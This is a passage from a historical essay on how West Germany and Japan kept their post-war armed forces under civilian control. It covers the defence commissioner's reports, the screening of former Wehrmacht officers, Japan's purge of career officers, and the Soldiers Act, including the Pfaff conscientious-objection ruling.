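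Grolman mainly criticised the Bundeswehr for growing too fast. One battery had had ten commanders in three years, so soldiers and superiors hardly knew each other. He thought the officers, unlike those of the Reichswehr, accepted democracy without reservation, though many were still unfamiliar with how it worked. One 22-year-old lieutenant told his sergeants that he wanted to become a general and would then give the Bundestag a dressing-down. His superiors reprimanded him, and he went to a battalion whose commander the ministry trusted to educate him.

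### The Heye affair

Grolman's successor, Hellmuth Heye, was a retired vice admiral and a former Christian Democratic deputy, so he was hard to dismiss as hostile to soldiers. In July 1963 a recruit in a paratroop training company at Nagold, in the Black Forest, collapsed on a march in the heat and died a few days later. Investigators found that the company's instructors had been bullying recruits. Courts convicted several of them, and the ministry disbanded the company.

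Heye reported to the Bundestag in the usual way at the start of June, in *Jahresbericht 1963* (Heye, 1964). That summer he also published three articles in the popular illustrated magazine *Quick*. He feared that the Bundeswehr could become a state within the state. According to *Am Anfang war Kampf* (Kompass, 2019), a column by a later commissioner, Heye saw attempts to restore absolute obedience and wrote that people mocked Innere Führung as the "soft wave".

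Heye had few other ways to reach the public. Commissioners could not yet speak in the Bundestag, even on their own reports, and one first did so in 1967. But many deputies resented that parliament's own officer had gone to a magazine. The government and the governing parties rejected his warnings, and he resigned in November. The Bundestag's *Jahresbericht 1964* (1965) records that the chief administrator had to run the office for several months, during Heye's absence and after his resignation.

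The Bundestag did take up the subject. On 11 December, at its *153. Sitzung* (1964), it elected another Christian Democrat, Matthias Hoogen, as commissioner. The same agenda included Heye's report and questions from the FDP, then in government, about the state of the Bundeswehr. Deputies were still debating both in January 1965.

### Was publicity the office's real power?

The Heye affair suggests that it was, but the cases of 1959 do not. The company commander lost his post because a general received letters, not because a newspaper had printed them. Berkhan reports that the authorities normally follow a commissioner's suggestions unless they can justify doing something else. Most superiors have their own reasons to stop a subordinate from mistreating recruits once they know about it, and the possibility that the case will appear in a report to parliament gives them another.

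Publicity matters more when superiors already know about an abuse and tolerate it, or when the fault is an attitude spread through the whole force, as Heye believed it was, which no single commander could have corrected. The Kompass column credits his alarm with a lasting effect, because Innere Führung and the idea of the soldier as a citizen in uniform became central subjects of parliamentary control. But the column is a commissioner's judgement of his own office, and the debate over Nagold would probably have continued without the articles. Heye also lost his working relationship with the people whose cooperation he needed by going public, so it seems a commissioner could use this power fully only once.

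### The report for 2025

Henning Otte, a Christian Democrat who had spent 20 years on the Defence Committee, succeeded Eva Högl of the SPD in June 2025. He presented the Bundestag's *Jahresbericht 2025 (67. Bericht)* (2026) on 3 March 2026. It lists 4,254 cases, up from 3,891 the year before, including 2,819 personal petitions, 913 incidents that units had to report, and 83 cases that arose from visits. That is about 23 cases per thousand soldiers, compared with about 14 in the 1970s. More complaints can mean worse conditions or greater trust in the office among soldiers.

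Otte's main finding is that the Bundeswehr needs more people. If volunteers alone cannot meet the government's target for growth, he considers a return to conscription the logical next step. He calls the command structures top-heavy, complains that disciplinary cases take too long, and warns that the forces can no longer use underfunding as an excuse.

The report cites a survey by the Bundeswehr's research centre in which 0.4 per cent of soldiers held consistently far-right views, compared with 5.4 per cent of the population. Soldiers may have answered more cautiously than civilians, even in an anonymous survey. Only 37 per cent of the soldiers thought that the Bundeswehr was doing enough against extremism. At a Bundeswehr university, some students reported extremist behaviour late because they did not trust the leadership to act.

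The most prominent case again concerned paratroopers. In October 2024, women soldiers at Lebach told Högl in confidence about hostility to women and possible sexual misconduct in a company of Paratroop Regiment 26 at Zweibrücken. Högl called for a study of unreported sexual misconduct, and the minister then commissioned one. Two women also reported incidents through their equality representative. From February 2025, the Bundeswehr looked into discriminatory remarks, right-wing extremism, antisemitism and drug use in the regiment.

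The investigation became extensive only after two women wrote to the minister and the commissioner in June. The press took up the story, and the regiment got a new commander. Otte made an unannounced visit to the regiment in October and briefed the Defence Committee several times. The investigations were still continuing in January 2026, when the army's chief presented a plan for closer supervision and broader career experience in the airborne troops.

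Högl had therefore heard of the problem about eight months before the large investigation began. The confidential conversation gave early warning, but the army still took a long time to respond.

### Complaints that return every year

Grolman's report criticised constant transfers, excessive rules and the separation of families for lack of housing. Otte's report still discusses families' difficulties with postings, now to Lithuania, as well as slow personnel offices and bureaucracy. In March 2025 the Bundestag's *Pressemitteilung zum Jahresbericht 2024 (66. Bericht)* (2025) described a massive personnel shortage and reported that soldiers who had qualified for promotion had to wait because the budget did not include enough posts.

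Some of these problems are probably permanent in any army that moves people around. Others suggest that the ministry can read about a defect for years without fixing it. The Blücher barracks in Berlin has needed a new kitchen since 2008. A temporary one opened in September 2025, and the permanent building is due by 2030. German soldiers in Lithuania went without air conditioning in their quarters from 2021 until 2025.

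The problem with the company commander in 1959 was much easier to solve, because a superior could remove him with a single order. Fixing a kitchen requires money, plans and a state building authority that has time for the work. The commissioner controls none of these, and repeating the complaint in the next report adds only a little pressure.

### Advocate or check on command?

In 1982 Berkhan saw himself first as parliament's controller of the armed forces, and he was already arguing against the idea that the commissioner was the soldiers' advocate before parliament. The forces had at first taken the office as a sign of mistrust. By his time they increasingly sought him out as a partner, and he sometimes had to remind them that his job was to check on them.

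The office has since moved closer to the view that Berkhan rejected. The Bundestag's *The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces* describes the commissioner as both an advocate for soldiers and an aid to parliamentary oversight, and Otte calls himself the soldiers' mouthpiece. In Table.Media's *Henning Otte* (2025), he said the Bundeswehr "needs more of everything". Press coverage of his report, such as Hallam's *Germany* (2026), led with recruitment.

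Calling for more soldiers and better equipment puts the commissioner on the same side as the minister and the generals. A commissioner who campaigns for a larger army might hesitate to publish something that would discourage recruits. Such campaigning also goes beyond what Berkhan thought the law allowed a commissioner to do on his own initiative.

The casework supports the criticism less than the public statements do. Personnel matters such as promotion, contracts and pay made up 2,924 of the 6,960 subjects the office recorded in 2025, while discipline and breaches of the law made up 872. Soldiers choose what to write about, and they would probably write less if the office ignored their pay. The women at Lebach might not have confided in the commissioner if soldiers had not seen the office as being on their side. Otte's campaign for more recruits did not stop him from making an unannounced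 visit to Zweibrücken.

The office has a more basic weakness as a check on command because it depends heavily on complaints from soldiers who feel wronged. Soldiers will report an officer who mistreats them but are less likely to report generals who mislead the minister, because few know about it and those who do may approve. Many men in the Black Reichswehr believed in what they were doing and would have had no reason to complain. The Bundestag and its Defence Committee can order the commissioner to investigate such matters, but neither assigned him a case in Grolman's first year.

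## Choosing officers from the defeated armies

A complaints office helps only if someone in the force objects to what he sees, so the outlook of the first officers mattered a great deal. But in both countries, nearly everyone who knew how to train a division or run a naval staff had learned it in the Wehrmacht or the imperial forces, whose conduct had made the new rules necessary. West Germany had a board of civilians and retired officers examine the senior applicants one by one. Japan at first excluded all career officers, then let them in once its new force was running.

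### The Himmerod memorandum

In October 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, fifteen former Wehrmacht officers met secretly at Himmerod Abbey in the Eifel hills to plan a West German army for Chancellor Adenauer. Three of his military advisers, the former generals Adolf Heusinger, Hans Speidel and Hermann Foertsch, led the work. Heusinger had headed the army's operations section during the war. The group's memorandum proposed conscription and twelve divisions, the number that the Paris Agreements later allowed.

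It also set conditions for the officers' help. According to the historian Bald, in *Die gespaltene Ausrichtung der Bundeswehr*, they demanded an end to the "defamation" of the Wehrmacht and the Waffen-SS (the SS's combat troops), declarations at home and abroad restoring the German soldier's honour, and an official effort to guide public opinion. A month earlier, Heusinger and Speidel had told an Allied representative that there would be no cooperation if the Americans executed the generals they held at Landsberg prison. The officers got much of what they wanted. In January 1951 General Eisenhower, NATO's supreme commander, publicly distinguished German soldiers from Hitler, and in December 1952 Adenauer told the Bundestag that his government respected all Germans who had fought honourably.

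Foertsch was in charge of the passage on the new force's inner order. He was an awkward choice, since Bald credits him with the wording of the 1934 oath to Hitler. After four days the draft contained nothing on reform. Wolf von Baudissin, a former major, then threatened not to sign, and the others let him insert a few sentences on it. He wrote that the force should be fundamentally new and not rely on the Wehrmacht's forms, that it must not become a state within the state, and that its soldiers should affirm democracy out of inner conviction. Baudissin later developed these ideas into Innere Führung.

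Bald thinks that the additions only hid a conflict between reformers and traditionalists, and that the reformers remained an isolated minority. He relies partly on interviews that Baudissin gave in the 1980s, and the other participants might have described the meeting differently. But the text supports him, because it calls both for a fresh start and for the honour of the old army. Someone who had not helped write it would have to judge which officers sincerely meant its sentences about democracy.

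### The Personnel Screening Board

Parliament gave the task of screening senior officers to a Personnel Screening Board. The board's final report, *Tätigkeitsbericht des Personalgutachterausschusses für die Streitkräfte* (1957), reprints the law of 23 July 1955 that created the board. The defence ministry could not hire anyone as a colonel or above, or at the equivalent naval ranks, until the board had found him personally suitable. The board took no instructions from anyone and could demand files from every public office. Helmut Schmidt, who wrote the Bundestag committee's report on the bill, explained that the screening stopped at colonels because the ministry expected to hire about 26 generals and 275 colonels, and another 680 lieutenant colonels would have been too many to examine.

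The government proposed 38 members for the board, and the Bundestag confirmed the whole list without debate so that nobody would seem to represent a party. The government thought this confirmation unconstitutional, but the committee insisted on it to give the board more authority. The members included professors, officials, a publisher and, by Molt's count, 20 former officers. One of the officers, Grolman, later became defence commissioner. Fabian von Schlabrendorff and Philipp von Boeselager had taken part in plots to kill Hitler, and Annedore Leber was the widow of a politician whom the Nazis had executed for resistance.

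The board judged applicants' personal suitability, which it took to mean character, politics and intellect, and left the ministry to assess military skill. Its best-known test was about the officers who had tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. An applicant had to accept that these officers had acted on conscience, and also to respect the many soldiers who had fought to the end out of a sense of duty. The plotters had broken their oath to Hitler, so his answer showed whether he still thought such an oath bound him whatever the orders. Naval officers had to explain their attitude to Karl Dönitz, Hitler's last naval commander and his successor. The board did not believe that anyone who held Dönitz up as a model could be a sincere democrat.

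The board also normally rejected men who had opposed Hitler as members of the "Antifa" groups in Soviet prison camps. Hatred of communism was not enough to pass either. The board complained that many officers who had returned late from Soviet captivity had little else to offer politically, and suggested books and special courses for them.

Each file went by lot to one of the board's subcommittees, where two members studied it. At first some files contained only the applicant's own account of his life. The subcommittees sent more than 5,000 enquiries to former comrades, employers, parties and public offices, and used a list of prison camps to find witnesses to an applicant's conduct in captivity. They then usually talked to the applicant and voted on a recommendation. The full board needed a two-thirds majority to find him suitable. From September 1956, every general and admiral also had to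 give the board a short talk, and one of the topics was the military and moral limits of obedience.

| Applicants | Examined | Accepted | Rejected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals and admirals | 83 | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| Colonels and naval captains | 375 | 321 | 38 | 16 |
| Lower ranks considered for senior posts | 95 | 88 | 4 | 3 |
| Border guard officers | 47 | 30 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 600 | 500 | 51 | 49 |

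Molt's totals differ slightly, with 53 rejections and 47 withdrawals.

The board thus rejected about one in eleven of the men it decided on. That rate understates the screening, because the ministry had already sorted the applicants and the prospect of an examination kept others away. Molt reports that two well-known generals, Walther Wenck and Hermann von Oppeln-Bronikowski, refused to appear because they found it degrading. But the board had published its principles in October 1955, so every later applicant knew what he ought to say about 20 July. The *Deutsche Zeitung* asked at the time how anyone could know whether declarations made to order were sincere.

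### The rejected planners

In December 1955 journalists learned that the board had turned down some of the men who had planned the new army. Molt names six, including Kurt Fett, who had represented West Germany in the talks on a European army, and Hellmut Bergengruen, who ran the ministry's army section. The press reported that the board had rejected the men because of their views on the 20 July plot against Hitler, but the board gave no reasons, even to the minister. Bergengruen advertised in the national newspapers for a job in industry, describing himself as a colonel whom the board had rejected.

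The press cuttings that the Personalgutachterausschuß reprinted show that opinion was divided. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* wrote that parliamentary control had taken effect for the first time in German military history. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* compared the board to an inquisition, because a rejected man could hardly answer charges that nobody would tell him. Both had a point. The board had shown that it could refuse the minister's own staff, which no civilian body could have done to the Reichswehr. But it justified withholding its reasons by arguing that an applicant had no right to a post, which is a weak argument when he has already done the work for years.

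The board's decisions were also less final than the law provided. One of the six, Albert Schindler, won his case in court, joined the Bundeswehr in 1959 and became a brigadier general. Molt writes that in 1957 Defence Minister Strauss overrode the board in two cases, including that of Heusinger, who was by then Inspector General, the country's most senior soldier. The law gave a minister no such power, and the board maintained that it had exercised its rights without yielding to anyone.

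The ministry still decided whom to propose. Molt sees a pattern of personal ties in its early choices, which favoured general staff officers first, then wartime comrades of Heusinger and Speidel, and only then outstanding field commanders. The board asked for more officers from the front and got some. An old network was therefore still choosing its own members, though outsiders could now reject its candidates.

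### Lieutenant colonels, recruits and former SS men

The board could only propose guidelines for choosing applicants below the rank of colonel. It wanted every recruiting panel to include two respected citizens, chosen with the help of the state governments. The ministry never appointed them, so nobody independent of it helped to examine those applicants. The panels had already been working for some time when the ministry sent them the guidelines in May 1956. They relied on a psychological questionnaire, although the guidelines ruled out such tests for men with a good war record. The board objected that the questions allowed opposite judgements, including on the plot to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, and eventually settled for fewer questions and a longer conversation.

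The guidelines barred former generals and colonels of the Waffen-SS, except those transferred there without their consent. Lower ranks needed a special examination and had to prove that they had broken with the ideas of National Socialism and of the Waffen-SS. The board later discovered that the panels had let in a fairly large number of them without one. It got the ministry to set up a separate commission with at least two civilian members, and asked the commission to examine the men already hired. In November 1957 the board added a stricter rule for anyone who had served in the Death's Head units, which had supplied concentration camp guards. The Bundeswehr would take such men only if their later conduct counted in their favor.

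By September 1956 the Bundeswehr had accepted about 500 of some 3,100 applicants from the Waffen-SS, but only 33 of the 1,310 who applied as officers. By 1959 its officer corps included about 300 former SS officers.

### What became known about the men admitted

The Wehrmacht's share was far larger. In 1959, about 12,400 of the Bundeswehr's 14,900 officers had been officers in the Wehrmacht or the Reichswehr. The *Ergänzende Hinweise zum Traditionserlass*, the Bundeswehr's July 2024 guidance on military tradition, puts the number of former Wehrmacht soldiers of all ranks taken into the Bundeswehr at around 40,000.

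Molt concludes that screening was right and necessary, although the army lost some able leaders because of it. He notes that no other West German federal institution put all its leading staff through such a test, and he thinks it spared the Bundeswehr scandals over its generals' pasts. He overstates the last point. In January 1956 Captain Karl-Adolf Zenker told the navy's first volunteers that officers had wondered whether they could begin work while their former commanders-in-chief, Dönitz and Erich Raeder, were still in prison after their convictions at Nuremberg. The speech caused a row in the Bundestag, but Zenker still became head of the navy in 1961.

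A more troubling case came to light in 2014, in files of the West German intelligence service. Around 1950 a former colonel, Albert Schnez, had secretly organised about 2,000 veterans to form an army if the Soviet Union attacked. The organisation was unauthorised and clearly resembled the Black Reichswehr. Schnez joined the Bundeswehr as a brigadier general in 1957, so the board must have cleared him, and he went on to lead the army. It is impossible to say whether the board's members knew about his organisation, because the board had its examination files destroyed. This protected the applicants, but historians cannot check the board's judgements.

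Everyone involved knew that Heusinger had helped to plan the invasion of the Soviet Union. The board asked mainly how a candidate had behaved towards his comrades and what he now thought of the Nazi regime. Its guidelines excluded anyone guilty of crimes against humanity, but in the 1950s few people looked closely at how ordinary staff work in the east had made such crimes possible.

Under the 2024 guidance, commanders were to weigh any personal guilt of the founding generation against its achievements. One example was Erich Topp, a submarine commander who had joined the Nazi Party and the SS in the 1930s, became a Bundeswehr admiral, and later criticised both his own past and Dönitz. Another was Franz Pöschl, who had sat on the screening board and rose to lieutenant general in the Bundeswehr, although the Bundestag committee had understood that no board member would seek a military post.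 The ministry withdrew the guidance within weeks, after critics objected that it made wartime combat skill a source of tradition.

### Japan's purge and the Hattori group

In January 1946 the American occupation barred all career officers of the imperial forces from public office. The purge eventually covered about 210,000 people, roughly four in five of them military men. It applied regardless of what an individual had done or thought.

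When MacArthur ordered Japan to form the National Police Reserve in July 1950, these men were therefore ineligible. His intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, wanted to make an exception for Hattori Takushirō, a former colonel who had headed the operations section of the Army General Staff and served as secretary to the wartime prime minister, Tōjō. Willoughby had employed Hattori and several colleagues to write a history of the war, and they had meanwhile drawn up plans for a new army with themselves in its leading posts. Prime Minister Yoshida and the occupation's Government Section opposed them, and MacArthur turned them down. Heusinger, who had held much the same job in the German army as Hattori had in the Japanese one, became West Germany's first Inspector General.

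The decision looks wise in hindsight. According to a 1952 American intelligence report, made public decades later, Hattori's circle had considered killing Yoshida in a coup. The coup never took place, and the report may have been based only on gossip.

The top uniformed post went instead to Hayashi Keizō, the Home Ministry official, who had no military career, though his father had been a lieutenant general. But the Reserve always included veterans, because the purge did not generally cover conscripts or reserve officers, and many of them enlisted.

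### Letting the officers in

The Reserve soon needed people who could command battalions and run staffs. According to Miyamoto, the occupation authorities were divided over admitting former officers, and Yoshida's government was reluctant, so the Reserve recruited its ordinary members first. By the summer of 1951 both had agreed to admit former officers, because the war in Korea had made the need seem urgent. Some members of the Diet warned of a return to militarism but did not press the point.

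About 245 graduates of the military academies' last classes entered first, in June 1951. They had been too young to hold any responsibility in the war. About 800 more men, including majors and lieutenant colonels, followed between October and December, and around ten former colonels joined in 1952. They were few in a force of 75,000, but they had the training for its more important posts. Yoshida's military adviser, the former general Tatsumi Eiichi, helped choose them and kept Hattori's circle out.

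The maritime force that Japan founded in 1952, by contrast, drew nearly all of its first officers from the Imperial Navy. Former naval officers had helped plan the force, and the navy's minesweeping crews had kept clearing wartime mines under the occupation.

Frank Kowalski, the American colonel who was chief of staff to the Reserve's advisers, believed that the delay made it possible to form a modern, democratic army. Miyamoto reports this view without disputing it. It is plausible because the officers of 1951 entered an organisation that already had its own chief, American manuals and a civilian headquarters, and they were too few and too junior to remake it. But Kowalski was judging his own work. The delay also had drawbacks. Many of the first commanders hardly knew their jobs, and even after 1951 the civilian officials distrusted the uniformed side for its links with the old army.

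### The bar that the Diet removed

The government's 1952 bill on the National Safety Force would have barred both former imperial officers and officers of the new forces from senior posts in the Internal Bureau. Members of Yoshida's Liberal Party objected that the ban on imperial officers violated the constitution's guarantee of equality, and the Diet removed that ban.

Two law professors, Tanaka Jirō and Ōishi Yoshio, had testified that the ban was compatible with equality. Ōhashi Takeo, the minister responsible, nevertheless agreed to delete it. He argued that the old army no longer existed, so civilian control needed a rule only for people now under military command, and that singling out the old army's veterans would cause friction. The opposition feared that the generals would return through the ministry. Ōhashi promised that the government would not appoint them, and said it could accept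 the deletion because it was determined enough to keep them out without a law.

A promise like this binds only the ministers who make it. Yoshida's government also promised in 1954 that no former officer would sit on the National Defence Council. The exclusion weakened quickly in the uniformed forces. A former imperial officer took over the Ground SDF in 1957. Genda Minoru, who had helped plan the attack on Pearl Harbor, became head of the Air SDF in 1959, and a former naval officer succeeded Hayashi in 1964.

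Yoshida's government did more in the long run by founding a new academy. Its head was Maki Tomoo, a political scientist who had studied in Britain. The academy trained cadets from all the services together because the old army and navy had been bitter rivals. Its first graduates reached the top posts only around 1990.

### A board or a delay?

Unlike a ban on all career officers, a board can distinguish officers like Baudissin from officers like Foertsch. Germany's board, the Personalgutachterausschuß, also made every future general explain himself to civilians, and it thought that this in itself taught applicants that the military was subordinate to civilian authority. But a clever applicant can deceive a board, and Germany's examined only the most senior men. Although Japan's purge was unfair to officers who had done nothing wrong, nobody could avoid it by persuading an examiner, and it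 gave the new force a year to form its own habits. Once Japan relaxed the exclusion, it had no independent body to examine the men it admitted.

We cannot tell which method worked better, because nobody can observe the Bundeswehr without its board or a Police Reserve under Hattori. Neither force has tried to seize power, but both also had foreign troops beside them and a public wary of soldiers, and each was founded only once. The closest comparison is within Japan, where former officers dominated the navy from the start but joined the army late. The Maritime SDF has not been noticeably harder to control than the Ground SDF. This is weak evidence against Kowalski's view, since navies are seldom in a position to threaten a government.

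The later failures also suggest that officers' origins only partly explain them. The Mitsuya study of 1963 fits the fear of the old officers fairly well, since most men senior enough to lead it had probably started in the imperial forces. But the Ground Staff Office hid the South Sudan logs more than seventy years after those forces had ceased to exist. In Bonn in 1966, Panitzki, whom the board's rules covered, kept to the ministry's position on the Starfighter out of loyalty. Questions about 20 July would hardly have revealed that weakness, and a more obedient officer might have done the same.

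## Innere Führung and the soldier's conscience

Screening can keep some officers out of an army, but it does not determine how the rest will respond to a bad order. West Germany tried to influence their response through law and training. Its leadership doctrine, Innere Führung (literally "inner leadership"), treats the soldier as a citizen in uniform, bound by law and conscience.

### Baudissin's citizen in uniform

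Wolf von Baudissin, who had got a few sentences on reform into the Himmerod memorandum, later ran the office that planned the new force's internal order. According to Bald, he told the officers at Himmerod that he wanted to help resume a reform that had stalled in 1819. The officers took this as a tribute to the Prussian army, which Gerhard von Scharnhorst had modernised during the wars against Napoleon. But Baudissin meant the political reforms of Scharnhorst's time, and wanted the constitution's freedoms to apply inside the barracks too.

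Baudissin's reasoning was partly moral. He thought a soldier would hardly risk his life for rights he had never enjoyed in service, and so should keep as many of them as military duty allowed. The Bundeswehr's *Innere Führung* slides for basic training still carry the motto that whoever defends human dignity must treat people with dignity. Baudissin also argued, on practical grounds, that modern weapons depend on specialists who often know more than their superiors and may have to act without orders, and that drill alone does not produce such people. He still wanted soldiers to obey, but because they understood an order's purpose, which would also help them notice when an order had no proper purpose.

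The Bundestag's Defence Committee accepted much of this when it revised the Soldiers Act in 1955 and 1956. Its rapporteur, Merten, wrote in *Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für Verteidigung* that a modern force could have no blind obedience. The committee put soldiers' civil rights before their duties because it thought the state had to respect those rights before it could demand those duties. It admitted that a law could not create a democratic spirit by itself, and that commanders and officials would have to put it into practice. The Bundeswehr opened a school for Innere Führung in 1956, and the ministry made the doctrine a service regulation in 1972.

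### What the Soldiers Act requires

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten* (1956), the Soldiers Act, gives soldiers the same civil rights as other citizens, limited only by their statutory duties. Four of its sections matter most for command.

Under section 8, a soldier must recognise the free democratic order of the Basic Law and defend it through his whole conduct. The government's bill had required soldiers to profess their belief in this order. The committee weakened this to recognition because it could not expect belief from every conscript, and a forced profession would only produce lip service. Soldiers may still criticise the state. In a judgment of March 2025, reproduced by Omnilex (2025), the Federal Administrative Court held that neither state nor society has an interest in uncritical soldiers. But a soldier breaches his duty when he denigrates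 the democratic order itself or calls on others to break the law.

Section 10 allows superiors to give orders only for official purposes and within international law, statutes and service regulations. It makes them responsible for the orders they give.

Section 11 requires soldiers to carry out orders fully, conscientiously and without delay, with some exceptions. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten* (1955), exempted only orders that would require a crime. The committee added orders that violate human dignity and orders with no official purpose. It was thinking of superiors who harass their men or use them for private errands. One of its precedents came from the Wehrmacht's highest court, which had ruled that a man need not obey an unlawful order that damaged his honour, health or livelihood so badly that nobody could expect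 him to obey.

Section 10 forbids a superior to give an order that breaks a service regulation, but if that is the order's only fault, Section 11 normally still requires the soldier to carry it out and complain afterwards. The drafters wanted to keep small disputes about legality from stopping the army's work.

Section 33 provides for lessons in civics and international law. Instructors may not present only one side of a political question, a rule that the 1955 bill lacked. The lessons are partly meant to make section 11 effective, since a soldier who does not know that killing prisoners is a crime may not recognise an order to kill them as criminal.

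The oath gave the committee more trouble than any of these. Many people distrusted all military oaths after soldiers had sworn obedience to Hitler by name in 1934, and four of the five church and freethinkers' representatives whom the committee heard advised against one. A motion for an oath for career and fixed-term soldiers failed in the committee on a 13 to 13 tie. The final law restored the oath for these soldiers and gave conscripts a pledge instead. In both texts, soldiers promise to serve the Federal Republic loyally and to defend the German people's rights and freedom bravely, but neither text mentions the Basic Law, which the government's bill had named. The civil-rights group Humanistische Union's *Ein problematischer Eid* objects that democrats have since 1847 wanted soldiers to swear to the constitution. Weimar's soldiers swore to theirs, which suggests that the wording matters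 less than the critics think.

### Orders a soldier must refuse, and orders he may refuse

The duty to refuse a criminal order, the freedom to ignore an improper one, and conscientious objection have different conditions and consequences, though people often confuse them.

A soldier must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who obeys anyway is guilty if he realised that the act was a crime or if this was obvious from what he knew. Under the old military penal code, in force from 1872 until the end of the Second World War, a subordinate could be punished for obeying such an order only if he knew of its criminal purpose. Merten explained that the wider rule was for people without scruples, who could otherwise say it had never occurred to them that the act was a crime.

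A soldier need not obey an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, but he commits no offence by obeying it unless it also involves a crime. The Bundeswehr training slides *Befehl und Gehorsam* give the example of a superior who tells a soldier to clean the superior's private car. If a soldier refuses an order because he wrongly believes it is of this kind, he escapes responsibility only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not have been expected to use a legal remedy instead.

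Under Article 4, paragraph 3, of the Basic Law, the state may not force anyone to perform armed service against his conscience. This right concerns armed service as a whole. A career soldier recognised as an objector has to leave the Bundeswehr, and the law treats this as a discharge at his own request, according to Haufe's *Soldatengesetz § 46 Entlassung*. Applying for recognition does not suspend his duties. In a case that the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz documents, the Federal Court of Justice held that a conscript already in the army had to obey until the authorities recognised him as an objector.

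Until 2005 it was unclear what should happen to a soldier who accepted military service but could not in good conscience carry out a particular order. The third row of this table comes from the Pfaff case.

| Reason for refusing | What the soldier may do | Main condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The order requires a crime | He must refuse | If he obeys, he is guilty if he knew or it was obvious |
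| The order violates dignity or has no official purpose | He may refuse | He may be punished for an avoidable mistake |
| His conscience forbids this order | He may refuse | He must show a serious conflict and raise it promptly |
| His conscience forbids all armed service | He may apply for recognition and leave | He must obey until he gains recognition |

The word "obvious" is open to interpretation. In 2004 instructors of a training company at Coesfeld staged mock hostage-takings in which they tied up and mistreated recruits. In *BGH 1 StR 158/08* (2009), the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) treated the exercises as degrading and overturned acquittals of instructors. The court had to consider when a subordinate who thinks his superiors have approved something lawful should recognize that it is unlawful. Several instructors had taken part, which suggests that a group can easily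 mistake abuse for tough training.

### Major Pfaff and the software project

In early 2003 Major Florian Pfaff was working on SASPF, a project to run the Bundeswehr's supply, personnel and accounting on common business software. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March, Germany did not join them, but it let American aircraft cross its airspace, guarded American bases and sent crews for AWACS flights over Turkey. Pfaff thought the war was illegal and asked whether his software might support it. His superior could not rule that out and would not discuss the war's legality.

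Before refusing, Pfaff spoke to a military chaplain, an army doctor and the defence commissioner's office, and wanted to hear arguments against his view. He also spent a week under psychiatric examination, which found no illness, according to Humanistische Union's *HU macht Radio*. His superiors then ordered him to continue, and he refused.

A military court demoted Pfaff to captain in February 2004, according to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance*. Both sides appealed. Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* reports that the Bundeswehr's disciplinary attorney wanted him dismissed from the army. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, which restored his rank.

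Hebeler agrees with the result in the legal commentary *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, but thinks much of the 126-page judgment is unnecessary. In the fairly short argument that decided the case, the court noted that section 11 requires soldiers to carry out orders conscientiously, which means they have to think about them. It then held that the general freedom of conscience in Article 4, paragraph 1, also protects soldiers, including those who have never applied for recognition as objectors.

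The court next asked whether Pfaff had made a decision of conscience. It defined this as a serious moral decision, in terms of good and evil, that a person feels absolutely bound to follow and could not act against without real distress. Judges may examine whether the conflict is serious and deep, but not whether the person's conclusion is right. Pfaff's many conversations were good evidence that his conflict was serious.

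Finally, the court had to reconcile Pfaff's freedom of conscience with the minister's command authority under Article 65a. A soldier must tell his superiors about a conflict of conscience as early as possible and not at an awkward moment. They must take it seriously, give him the relevant facts, and look for other duties that avoid the conflict. Pfaff had met his obligation, but his superiors had not explained the legal questions about Iraq, although this was part of their job, and apparently never considered moving him to other work.

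The court also spent nearly thirty pages on the war itself and found "grave concerns" about its legality and about Germany's help. Newspapers concentrated on those pages. Hebeler argues that they had no place in the judgment, because by the court's own test only Pfaff's conviction mattered. He is right about the logic, but it means that a soldier with absurd legal opinions could pass the same test if he held them sincerely enough.

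### Did the ruling make command unworkable?

Critics feared that the ruling would let soldiers refuse any order they disliked. Hebeler discusses narrower objections from two military lawyers. Dau thought that Pfaff had shown only legal doubts, not a crisis of conscience. Schafranek argued that the Bundeswehr's ability to function should come first if a refusal seriously damaged it. Hebeler answers that the standard of proof is high, and that Pfaff won largely because of bad personnel management. A transfer might have ended the dispute before it reached court.

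The defence ministry tried to limit the ruling's effects through guidance for its legal advisers. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, the ministry said it wanted to respect conscience while affecting readiness as little as possible. It also argued that soldiers could not have relied on the criminal ban on preparing a war of aggression, even if the Iraq war had been one, because the ban covered only soldiers in certain positions. In *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen*, opposition deputies led by Hänsel, Schäfer and colleagues (2006) questioned the government about the guidance and complained that the ministry had reversed the ruling's meaning. The Deutscher Bundestag (2006) printed their text with the government's reply.

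No wave of refusals followed. In 2007 Lieutenant Colonel Jürgen Rose asked not to work on the deployment of Tornado aircraft to Afghanistan, and his superiors gave him other duties, much as Hebeler had recommended. The courts have also remained strict. In March 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, which had acquitted Pfaff, upheld the dismissal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to get vaccinated against COVID-19 (*Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung*, 2025). The case does not directly test the Pfaff rule, because the court did not list freedom of conscience among the provisions at issue, but it gives soldiers little reason to think that refusing is easy.

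The critics' fear is more plausible in combat, where a platoon under fire cannot wait while a superior explains international law, than in an office, where the army can find another software officer within weeks. The court's condition about timing partly addresses this problem, but the court has not yet had to apply it to a soldier who first discovers his objection when he sees the target.

### Generals who wanted to drop the "mask"

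The complaint that Innere Führung weakens an army is much older than the Pfaff case. In March 1969 Major General Hellmut Grashey, the army's deputy chief, told officers at the staff college in Hamburg that Innere Führung was a mask the army had put on for political reasons and should now take off. Heye had warned of this attitude five years earlier.

That June, Albert Schnez, the army's chief and the former organiser of the secret veterans' force, gave the minister a study on the army's internal order. It demanded a "root and branch" reform of both the Bundeswehr and society to restore the army's fighting strength. Schnez believed that soldiering was unlike any civilian occupation and that civilian values had made troops harder to lead. The press obtained the study in December.

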